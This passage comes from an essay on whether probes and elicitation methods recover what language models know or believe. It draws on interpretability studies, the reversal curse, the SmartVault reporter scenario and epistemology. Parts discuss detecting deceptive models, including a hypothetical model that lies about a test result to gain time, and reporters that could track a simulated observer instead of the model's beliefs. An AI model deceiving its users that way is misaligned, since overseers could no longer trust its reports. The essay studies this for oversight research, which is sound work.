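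To see which parts of the network produced each answer, they garbled the subject's name and then restored the original activations one place at a time. The middle layers at the end of the subject's name mattered most for recalled facts, and the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most for guesses. No single place was decisive for shortcuts. When they mixed the three kinds in equal parts, the average looked like recall, although two-thirds of the answers weren't recalled. A small classifier trained on these measurements sorted new cases into recall, shortcut, guess and ordinary text with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.78, compared with 0.25 by chance.

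This is good evidence that the mechanisms differ, but weaker evidence that we could tell which correct answers are lucky. All the shortcut examples were about invented people and all the recall examples were about well-known subjects, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell famous names from unfamiliar ones. The invented people also have no real birthplaces, so none of the shortcut answers was right by luck. Astrid Lindgren would probably belong to neither group, because she is famous enough for a model to have learned her birthplace and her name would trigger the filter. A model might well use both routes to "Sweden", and the 510 suspicious completions may include some such cases. Saynova and colleagues say that their filters can identify only possible shortcuts, and that the filters missed some questionable cases.

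Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a signal that bears more directly on recall. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction represents something recognizable. In Gemma 2 models, they found some directions that switch on almost only for names the model can recall facts about, and others that switch on for names it can't. One direction responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". This pair worked for players, films, cities and songs, and the pattern also held on 283 songs released after the models' training text ended.

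Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" direction in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, which then refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" direction made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" direction works partly by weakening the attention to the name that the model needs to look up facts about the person.

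Even if a model recognizes a name, it may not have recalled a particular answer. It may know which team a player is in and guess where he was born. The labels are also imperfect, because Ferrando and colleagues called a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and they acknowledge that it could have guessed some of them. A model with a 30% chance of guessing each of four facts correctly would get two or more right about 35% of the time without knowing anything about the person.

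They also looked for a signal just before the answer and found a direction that separates correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. It is active on text such as a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The score understates how well the direction detects guessing, because some guesses are correct. If a model recalls half its answers, guesses the other half, and is right on 30% of the guesses, a perfect detector of guessing would have an AUROC for correctness of about 0.88, because it would treat the lucky guesses just like the wrong ones. Even so, 0.73 means that correct and wrong answers overlap a lot, and nobody has tested this direction on answers known to be guesses.

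The model's confidence is a poor alternative. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then put a harmless-looking passage before each one, such as a message from a child asking for help with a school project. The model sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Depending on the model and the measure, 10% to 40% of these wrong answers had confidence above the threshold that best separated confident errors from confident correct answers, and many correct answers fell below it. The same confident errors appeared under two different passages much more often than chance would predict, so they weren't noise.

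A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the models had the right answers available by nudging their activations in a direction meant to make answers more accurate. This corrected up to 22% of the errors on questions that the model could otherwise answer, and fewer than 8% of the errors on questions that it consistently got wrong. The gap suggests that the models had something to recover on the first group of questions. It doesn't show that they had recalled those answers, since a model can also give a shortcut answer consistently, and a nudge could bring that answer back just as well.

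Of these signals, Saynova and colleagues' measurements come closest to separating recall from luck, but only for simple completions in older models. The signal for a recognized name shows whether recall is possible, and confidence is less informative than either. None of them detects errors that cancel out. To find those, we would have to read the model's intermediate steps, such as which author it had identified before it named a country.

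### Facts that a model can give in one direction

Some states are right for a good reason, but only under narrow conditions. The best-known example is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each, and then asked about them in new words. When the training text put the description before the name, the model supplied the name 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it supplied the description 50.0% of the time. When the questions reversed the training order, accuracy was 0.1% and 0.0% respectively, and the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

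They saw something similar with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of a celebrity 79% of the time, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the names of the parents it had found, it could name the child only 33% of the time. This result is harder to interpret, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 was trained on, and it may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. The models could work out that B is A when a prompt contained "A is B", so the failure isn't one of logic.

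Researchers have since found ways to reduce the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data and raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on reversed questions from near zero to 50%. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) suggests that left-to-right training causes the problem, since models that had learned what an inverse relation means still failed, and training on both orders largely removed the failures.

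A model that answers in both directions may still not have a single state for the fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested training methods that hide parts of a sentence and make the model fill them in. On the invented celebrities, these raised reversed accuracy to 45.0% in Gemma-3 4B and 86.4% in a BERT model. Reversed accuracy stayed at 0% unless training sometimes hid the first-named item, so that the model had to predict it from the rest. The activations for a fact and its reverse also stayed far apart, and in Gemma a simple probe couldn't distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stores two entries, though they can't rule out a more complicated link between them.

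The strongest recent models still show a gap, and Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, offer a useful way to describe it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight answers to each question. If g(q) is the share of gradable answers to question q that are correct, then

a model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one question that restores the fact's original context,

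a model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for every one of four questions without that context, two in each direction.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models encoded but didn't directly know. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones. For example, a model might be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. However, the models were no worse at reversed questions when they could choose the answer from a list.

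### Knowledge within limits, or none?

One argument for counting a one-directional state as knowledge is that we already do so with people. Many of us can sing the next line of a song but not the previous one, and nobody concludes that we don't know the song. Berglund and colleagues' model gave the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions, in wordings it hadn't trained on, and it gave different names for different descriptions, so its answers weren't lucky. A defender of safety can add that answering a reversed question is a different way of forming a belief, so failures there don't make the forward answers unsafe.

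"Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" and "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" report the same fact. Someone who understood and remembered the first sentence would at least find "Tom Cruise" a more likely answer to the reversed question than a random name. Berglund and colleagues' model didn't do even that with the invented facts it was trained on, which suggests that it had learned to follow one string of words with another and had no state for the facts. Calderon and colleagues' definition includes this test, since it requires all four questions.

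That demand has no obvious stopping point. If we added a fifth question with the child's message in front of it, some facts that had counted as known would no longer count, and a sixth could remove more. The first view runs into the generality problem again, since any state, even a lucky one, is reliable under narrow enough conditions.

A state that is right only under narrow conditions counts as knowing within them if we can recognize the conditions without knowing the answer, and if what the state indicates still varies with the facts under those conditions. A sundial works only in sunshine, but we can see that the sun is shining without knowing the time, and the shadow moves as the time changes. A clock stopped at 4:20 is right only at 4:20, so we would already have to know the time to tell whether it was right, and its hands stay in the same place whatever the time.

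A good test score doesn't establish either of these. Suppose we test the state that switches on for any famous city on 100 true statements about capitals and 100 false ones that name obscure towns. If 95 of the capitals are famous, the state switches on 95 times and is right every time. If we replace the obscure towns with famous cities that aren't capitals, such as Milan, it switches on 195 times and is right 95 times, so its reliability falls from 100% to 49%. A state with a real but limited competence might switch on for 95 of the true statements and 5 of the false ones in both tests. Its reliability would be 95% each time, slightly worse than the first state's on the first test. The first state did well on that test only because the false statements happened to name obscure towns, and we can find such accidents only by changing features of the test that the claimed limits don't mention.

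By this standard, a quirky model's stated answers count as knowledge within limits, because anyone can see whether a prompt names Alice, and the answers under her name follow the facts. A state that infers a person's birthplace from their name does not count. We can easily recognize a Swedish-sounding name, but for all such names the state indicates Sweden, wherever the person was born, so it is like the stopped clock. It is still useful evidence about where a stranger was born, just as the odds are good evidence that a lottery ticket has lost.

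GPT-4's state about Tom Cruise's mother also passes, because GPT-4 names different parents for different celebrities, and we can tell whether a question asks for the parent or the child. But someone who wants to know who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is can't use that state directly, because the question that works already contains his name. They would have to ask about candidates one at a time. Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice results suggest that this would often work, as long as the right name was on the list.

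## Should elicitation aim at what a model believes or at what it knows?

An elicitation method could aim to recover what a model knows, everything it believes, including its mistakes, or any information it uses, whether or not that information amounts to a belief. Whether a lucky or one-directional state counts as knowledge matters only for the first target. Researchers can often ignore the choice of target because a capable model is mostly right on the questions they test it with, so all three give nearly the same answers. The answers differ when the model is mistaken, lucky, or keeping track of somebody else's opinions.

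### Three targets

Suppose that on the night a thief tapes a photograph over the SmartVault's lens, four of the predictor's states affect its forecast.

| What the state indicates | Believed? | Known? | Used? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lens is covered (the predictor registered an edge sliding across the picture) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tape will hold until morning (it is already peeling) | Yes | No, it is false | Yes |
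| The guard is away on his rounds (he is, but the state indicates this every Friday) | Yes | No, it is right by luck | Yes |
| The diamond is safe, according to the guard (he is wrong, so he won't come to look) | No | No | Yes |

In the last row, the predictor may know what the guard thinks, but it doesn't believe that the diamond is safe. A method that treated the guard's view as the predictor's own would mislead the owner.

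The case for recovering beliefs is that they explain what a system does equally well whether they are true or false. The forecast for midnight makes sense only if we know that the predictor believes the tape holds. Herrmann and Levinstein hope that a method for reading beliefs will eventually show where a model makes consistent errors, even if its overall performance looks satisfactory. A method that recovered only knowledge couldn't show these errors, because false beliefs aren't knowledge.

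The case for aiming at knowledge is that people act on the answers. The owner asks about the lens because she has to decide whether to call the police, and the model's mistaken belief may lead her to the wrong decision even if the reporter conveys it faithfully. Mallen and colleagues had a similar goal.

The case for eliciting the information a model uses is that we can do so without deciding whether models have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text generally has none, because its states are there to predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein think a similar argument by Shanahan confuses a system's goal with its way of reaching that goal. They point out that natural selection favours reproduction, yet people track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*,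 mostly set the dispute aside. They want access to whatever in a model's weights causes consistently successful predictions.

Sometimes we want to find out what information a model used, rather than which statements it believes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. It might use a candidate's race or gender while giving different reasons for its recommendation. An auditor wants to know whether the model used the candidate's gender, and doesn't have to settle whether it believed anything about women.

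### Catching a lie and finding a covered lens

*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for catching deceptive models, aims to detect "knowing falsehoods". A transcript contains one if the model's last reply asserts some statement *s* and

Bel_M(¬*s* | C)

which means that the model M, given everything before the reply (C), believes that *s* is false. Despite the name, the definition doesn't mention knowledge, and it doesn't require *s* to be false. Suppose a model misreads a test log as showing that every test passed, and then tells the user that one failed in order to get more time. One test did fail, so the reply is true. It still counts as a knowing falsehood, and anyone who wants to catch dishonest models should want to catch this one.

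A method aimed at knowledge would miss replies that contradict a model's false beliefs, because knowledge must be true. If a model contradicted its own beliefs in 100 replies, and 20 of those beliefs were false, even a perfect detector of knowledge could catch at most 80. A method aimed at all the information a model uses would instead flag some honest answers. The predictor could honestly answer that the diamond is gone while also using the guard's opinion that it is safe, and a detector that looked for any conflict between replies and the states the model uses would flag that answer.

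It is hard to say in general what a model believes, so *Telling FIBS* distinguishes two kinds of falsehood. A falsehood is contextual if the transcript alone shows what the model believes, for instance because it contains the test log. All others are introspective, including those where the model acquired the belief in training. The difference between belief and knowledge matters less in contextual cases, because a belief based on a log will usually be true and well founded.

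The owner's question about the lens is harder to satisfy. Let *r* be the share of questions on which a method correctly reports what the predictor believes, and *q* the share on which the predictor's belief is true. If all the answers are yes or no and the two kinds of error are independent, then

share of right answers = *r* × *q* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *q*)

The second product covers answers that are right because two errors cancel. With *r* at 0.95 and *q* at 0.90, 86% of the answers are right. Swapping the two values also gives 86%, so the accuracy of the final answers doesn't show whether the method or the predictor makes more errors. Someone catching lies needs only a high *r*, but the owner needs both to be high. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, a perfect report of its beliefs will also be right only 60% of the time.

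### Four standards for a belief

If beliefs are the target, we need some way to tell when a state is one. With people, economists can pay for honesty. They ask someone for a probability *x* that a statement is true, and pay her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it is and 1 − *x*² dollars if it isn't. If her real credence is *p*, she expects

1 − *p*(1 − *x*)² − (1 − *p*)*x*²

which is highest when *x* = *p*. Someone with a credence of 0.8 expects 84 cents if she says so and 80 cents if she claims to be certain. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't collect the money, and we don't know that it would care about money if it could. But we can see all of its activations and change them, so they propose looking inside for a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and helps to decide the output. A candidate has to meet four standards, each of which it can meet to a greater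 or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what we decode from the state is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the state treats logically related sentences consistently, works for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and doesn't change when we rephrase a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding works across subjects. If a direction meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers, that would count as two ways of decoding.
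- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way it would rely on a belief, to work out what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the use standard with a prompt in which it is raining and the model can suggest taking an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes the model switch from the umbrella to the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using its representation of that claim. Uniformity, which requires a model to represent truth the same way across subjects, is the most practical of the standards because it is meant to let people read beliefs on subjects where they don't have the answers. Current models do poorly on it. Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions even for plain and negated statements about cities.

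Herrmann and Levinstein give two main reasons for requiring beliefs to be accurate, even though people often believe false things. First, we attribute beliefs partly to explain why a system succeeds, and true beliefs explain success. Second, interpreters need some initial assumptions. When you meet a speaker of an unknown language, you begin by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, and you leave subjects like monetary policy for later. Donald Davidson made a similar assumption the starting point of his theory of interpretation.

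They also consider a weaker standard, that the model draws reasonable conclusions from its evidence. By controlling the training text, we could give a model terrible beliefs that were reasonable given what it had read. But reasonableness is much harder to test, because nobody can say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. They concede that the standard might work better for models trained on specially made text. Slocum and colleagues' models would pass the accuracy test anyway, because the implanted claims were few compared with everything the models had right.

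The accuracy standard allows individual beliefs to be false but requires a state to be right across many cases. This makes it a reliability condition, assessed on questions that we can answer ourselves and expect the model to get right. Goldman used reliability to separate justified beliefs from other beliefs, while Herrmann and Levinstein use it to decide whether a state is a belief at all. Meeting the standard is only weak evidence that the state is accurate on hard questions, and the standard doesn't require sensitivity or safety.

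Accuracy alone also can't identify a belief, because on questions with settled answers, truth correlates with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. In Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier test with negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Negations are easy to add to a test, but there is no complete list of the other properties to test for.

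### Representations a model doesn't believe

The four standards have the most trouble ruling out a system's representations of what other people believe, such as the guard's opinion. A system that guards a diamond has good reason to track what the thief thinks, what the guard thinks, and what a well-equipped investigator would conclude the next morning. The investigator's conclusions are the hardest to rule out, because the system's simulation of them would be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and the system would use it. Those conclusions might match the system's own beliefs on every training question and differ only in the rare case where the system has detected something the investigator would miss. A reporter trained on those questions could learn to report the investigator's conclusions instead of the system's beliefs.

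This differs from ARC's worry about the human simulator, because here the reporter does read something from inside the system, though not the system's beliefs. The reporter may even be right more often than the people who trained it.

A system's beliefs could also have no single location. Its view might depend on a majority vote among several specialized parts, and a reporter could learn to read only one part that usually agrees with the majority. Other beliefs might be only implied by what the system stores, so the reporter would have to infer them. It might infer them correctly or just say what people usually say, and it would be hard to tell which.

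In principle, the standard of use can separate the investigator's view from the system's own. Changing the system's internal state that represents her conclusion should change its forecast of what she will do, but not its forecast of where the diamond is. Changing the system's own belief about the diamond might change both forecasts. Running this test in a real model requires knowing which outputs depend on which beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein admit that nobody has a good overall understanding of how any large model produces its text. They also admit that a model that aims to deceive would do better with more true beliefs.

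*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) is a recent example of the difficulty. Its truth probes, fitted to factual statements, carried over well to other sets of statements, but they may track how likely or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. The risk is greatest for the statements the study was about, plausible falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed. Reassuringly, a probe that separated the era's beliefs from what people then thought false had a direction nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the two probes at least measured different things.

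### What true labels select

A probe trained on labelled statements learns whatever best matches the labels, and the labels record what is true. Suppose a model holds false beliefs about 50 of 1,000 training statements, all of them popular myths. The internal state that carries its beliefs matches 950 of the labels. If another state represents what an encyclopedia would state, and the encyclopedia is right about all 1,000, training will favour that one. The probe will then indicate that the model rejects the myths, when in fact it believes them. Leaving the myths out of the training set doesn't fix this, because both states match all of the remaining 950 labels, so the labels can't distinguish them.

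To prevent this, we would label statements by what the model believes. Farquhar and colleagues note that nobody has a well-defined procedure for doing so, since our labels reflect what we know or what we think the model knows. Herrmann and Levinstein postpone the problem by first seeking a reliable way to identify true beliefs, which they expect to extend to false ones.

Some evidence suggests that the extension can work. Slocum and colleagues' probe mostly classified the falsehoods they had implanted as true, as a probe that reads beliefs should. A probe that tracked what an encyclopedia would say would have rejected them. But the falsehoods were implanted by training on documents that repeated them, so the probe may have followed what the training text mostly said. For a bare language model, it isn't obvious that representing what the training text mostly said is different from belief.

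### What consistency selects

The search method of Burns and colleagues uses no labels, so it doesn't penalize false beliefs. Unfortunately it doesn't particularly favour beliefs either. Farquhar and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. Take any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, and let *h* be 1 for yes and 0 for no. Now let the probe assign p⁺ = *h* to the "Yes" version of each question and p⁻ = 1 − *h* to the "No" version. The loss is

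(*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0

which is the best possible score. Their second theorem starts from any probe, including one that has found the truth. Choose any set of questions and flip the probabilities there, so that 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9. The loss stays the same, and by choosing the right questions to flip we can produce any set of answers we like. (They prove this for a corrected version of the loss. In the original, 0.9 and 0.2 cost 0.05, while the flipped pair, 0.1 and 0.8, costs only 0.02.)

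The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that the search finds them or that they could be as simple as a weighted sum, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In the first, they gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. They tried the search and two standard methods for finding the main division in a set of data. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, for all three. The two standard methods sorted the prompts largely by the added word. The search sorted them perfectly by that word in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting values. The activations showed both the division by sentiment and the division by added word, but the division by word was more prominent.

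Adding "Banana" to a dataset is artificial, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of each review. The experimenters had chosen these opinions at random. The methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model tuned to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

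In a third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question. The prompt showed her sorting earlier texts by topic correctly, except for those about companies, which she always mislabeled because she dislikes capitalism. On the half of the test texts that were about companies, almost half of the runs of the search gave Alice's wrong answer. The search did fairly well on other topics. The two standard methods mostly gave the correct topic.

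This resembles the problem of the guard's opinion, but Farquhar and colleagues don't know whether any probe found a representation of what Alice believes. When the prompt contained her opinion, the probe may only have detected whether two instances of the word "positive" or "negative" matched. The experiment about companies is harder to explain that way. They expect methods with further consistency conditions to rule out features like the bananas but not the views of simulated characters. Representing the views of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and those views are roughly consistent too. Burns had suggested there would be few enough such features for someone to list them and pick out the model's own, but Farquhar and colleagues think there are probably many.

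*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that Burns and colleagues' search scored 53% to 67% on three benchmarks, even with the most favourable layer and direction, while a newer unsupervised method scored 68% to 91%. These scores measure agreement with reference answers, which is what the owner of the SmartVault would want to know, but they don't show whose opinion a method has found, since a well-informed simulated character would also agree with the reference answers.

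### Can a model know something it doesn't believe?

So far we have assumed that a model believes whatever it knows. Radford's story of an examinee named Jean may be a counterexample. *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 2010) retells it. Jean is sure that he knows no English history. When asked for dates, he gets many right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth, but feels that he is guessing. Radford thought that Jean knew the date without believing it. If Radford was right, a method that recovered every belief could still miss some knowledge.

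Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel presented a similar case to passers-by at a university. Kate has memorized the date of the queen's death, but she panics in the last minute of an exam, can't recall it, and writes "1603" as a guess. Of 30 people asked whether she knew that the queen died in 1603, 87% said yes. Of another 30 asked whether she believed it, 37% said yes. Across five such stories, respondents attributed knowledge 77% of the time and belief 41% of the time. Of 40 people asked directly whether someone can know something without believing it, 21 said yes.

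Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, reply that "believe" can mean either consciously endorsing something or having it stored in one's mind. Kate believes the date in the second sense, because she has it stored and it guides her supposed guess. Panic keeps the belief from showing, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking when something hits it. When Rose and Schaffer reworded the questions to bring out this second sense, people mostly agreed that she believed it.

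This suggests being careful with measures of a language model's belief that depend on what it says, such as Hofweber and colleagues' credence. A model that assigns a low probability to the right answer may be in Kate's position. Rose and Schaffer's reasons for crediting her with a belief also suggest checking whether the model stores the information and whether that information guides its answer.

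Calderon and colleagues' models recalled some facts only after reasoning, much as Kate might remember a date after the exam, and it is reasonable to say that the models believed these facts all along. But in Gekhman and colleagues' most striking cases, the model never produced the answer that the probe ranked first. The information was available to the probe, but we have no sign that it was available to the model or guided anything it wrote. Calling this knowledge without belief would stretch Radford's example, because Jean at least gives the right dates. It is safer to call it information unless some change of prompt or procedure brings the answer out.

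### The world outside the activations

There is a simple argument that no method can read knowledge from a model's activations. If the model whose training text stopped in 2018 is given the sentence "The capital of Kazakhstan is called Astana" in 2018 and again in 2020, its activations are the same both times. A probe's output depends only on those activations, so it is the same too. But the model could know that the sentence was true only in 2018, because the capital had been renamed by 2020. Any probe will therefore be wrong about the model's knowledge in one of those years.

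The same reasoning applies to reliability, since how often a state is right depends on the world as well as on the network. So a probe could at most show what the model believes. To judge whether the belief is knowledge, we would need other evidence, mainly a record of how often such beliefs have been right.

Williamson (2000) offers one way to resist this, because he takes knowing to be a factive state, meaning that nobody can know something unless it is true. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are also factive. On this view, the model's mental state in 2018 was different from its mental state in 2020, even though nothing inside the network had changed. But the probe receives the same numbers in both years, so it can't tell the two states apart.

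A better reply is that internal evidence can bear on whether a belief is trustworthy. If we open a clock and find that the hands aren't attached to anything, we don't need another clock to know that it doesn't keep time. If we find that a model infers someone's birthplace from their name alone, we can discount the answer before checking any birthplaces. Finding the mechanism that usually recalls facts should raise our confidence somewhat, though that mechanism can also recall an error from the training data.

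The argument is also much weaker where the world can't vary independently of the network and its input. A sum has the same answer in 2018 and in 2020, and we can check a model's record on similar sums with a calculator. In the contextual cases in *Telling FIBS*, the transcript contains the evidence. For most facts about the world, however, the argument holds in a slightly weaker form. An elicitation method should aim to recover beliefs, including false ones, and anyone who wants to rely on those beliefs needs separate evidence that they are trustworthy, from both a track record and the mechanism. A method that tried to return only knowledge would have to discard the model's mistakes, which it couldn't do from the activations alone.

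### The road to Larissa

If the owner acts on true beliefs, it isn't obvious why she should care whether they are also knowledge. Plato raised the question in the *Meno*, where a traveller with a true opinion about the road to Larissa gets there just as surely as one who knows the way. Socrates answers that true opinions tend to run away unless they are tied down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates this with a road that at first seems to lead the wrong way. A traveller with merely a true belief might lose confidence and turn back, while one who knows the way would be less likely to.

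Linda Zagzebski made the problem harder for anyone who explains knowledge by reliability. A good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a machine that usually makes good coffee. Similarly, if we value reliable ways of forming beliefs only because they tend to produce true ones, then a reliable source seems to add nothing to a belief that is already true. Philosophers call this the swamping problem.

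Olsson (2011), in *The Value of Knowledge*, discusses David Armstrong's 1973 answer to why knowledge is better than mere true belief. Armstrong argued that someone with a mere true belief was right this time but will probably be wrong when the same sort of situation comes up again. Suppose two predictors both correctly indicate tonight that something covers the lens, but 95% of the first predictor's alarms are correct and only 20% of the second's. Their answers are equally good tonight, but in future the first will give about 75 fewer false alarms per hundred. Armstrong added that the advantage is greater when the method works over a wider range of situations, and that it almost vanishes if the situation will never recur.

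Olsson also finds an answer in Kant, who thought that we can properly pass a judgment on to others only if its grounds are valid for everyone. That suits elicitation quite well, since the owner is meant to adopt the predictor's conclusions and perhaps convince the police of them.

These answers explain why reliability is valuable, but not why we should also exclude cases like Smith's, where a well-grounded belief is true by luck. The philosopher Mark Kaplan held that excluding them adds nothing of value. Olsson suggests that it might, because when a person's reasoning depends on a false assumption, anyone who spots it can criticize her. Avoiding such criticism is a small benefit for the owner, but it could matter if a thief's lawyer questioned how she knew.

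Dutant (2012), in *The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge*, rejects Plato's assumption that knowledge is better than true belief. He thinks it confuses value with expected value, which is the average value over the ways things might turn out. This seems right about the coffee, and about the two predictors on the night when both are correct. But the swamping problem assumes that the belief is true, and the owner can't assume that. She asks the predictor because she can't already tell which answers are true, so she can act only on expected value.
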